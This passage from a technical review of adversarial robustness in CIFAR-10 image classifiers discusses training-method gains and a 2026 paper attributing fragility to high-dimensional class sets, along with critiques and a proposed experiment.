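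Other changes of method have brought smaller gains. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their larger transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 on the same supply of generated images, and robust accuracy rose from 72.2% to about 75%. A smaller transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, but 94% clean and 71% robust accuracy with Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of its update directions. A WideResNet scored about 67% robust accuracy with either optimiser. The generated images are the strongest evidence for attributing the shortfall to the training method, since they change how training uses a fixed set of photographs.

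### A mismatch between networks' classes and people's

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed that networks are fragile because they accept far too many inputs as members of each class. They estimated the dimension of the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence.

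1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Change it by gradient ascent until the network's confidence in the chosen class passes 90%.
3. Repeat many times, and compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the resulting images along their principal directions.
4. Take the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², as the dimension.

The ratio ranges from 1, when one direction has all the variance, to 3,072, when all 3,072 directions vary equally. It is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class. For an ordinary network's set it is about 3,060, so the set spreads in almost every direction of pixel space, and most of its members look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension, but the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Only their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer at 80 and dog at 133, produced samples that a person could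 recognise.

Salvatore and colleagues use geometry to explain the link. In a simple model where a class fills a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the squared distance from a random image to the class is at least about (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this is 2 when d is 3,060. An attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most about 3, so it can move nearly every image into any class.

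The same formula gives 470 when d is 250. A network at that level should withstand the attack easily, but such networks still fail on more than a quarter of test images. The model explains the fragility of ordinary networks much better than it explains the shortfall that remains after adversarial training.

A measured dimension near 3,072 is also partly a sign of the fragility it is meant to explain. If tiny changes can fool a network, step 2 barely alters the starting noise, so the samples keep the noise's high dimension. The 90% confidence threshold is also a problem, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. The set at 90% therefore leaves out most real members of the class, and an attacker can cause an error without reaching it.

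These results mostly favour the training method as the explanation. CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, had a dimension of about 2,650 when the researchers searched among images of CIFAR-10's size, so training on far more ordinary data did not remove the mismatch. Salvatore and colleagues also think generated images help because they bring the network's classes closer to the real distribution. However, the most robust of their 18 networks differ from the others in data, size and training recipe at once, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of the three.

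An experiment could test whether the mismatch causes the shortfall by adding a penalty on this dimension to adversarial training while keeping the images, the network and the computing budget fixed. If robust test accuracy rose, the mismatch would be a cause of the shortfall, and one that a better method can reduce. If the dimension fell but accuracy did not rise, the high dimension would be only a symptom of fragility.
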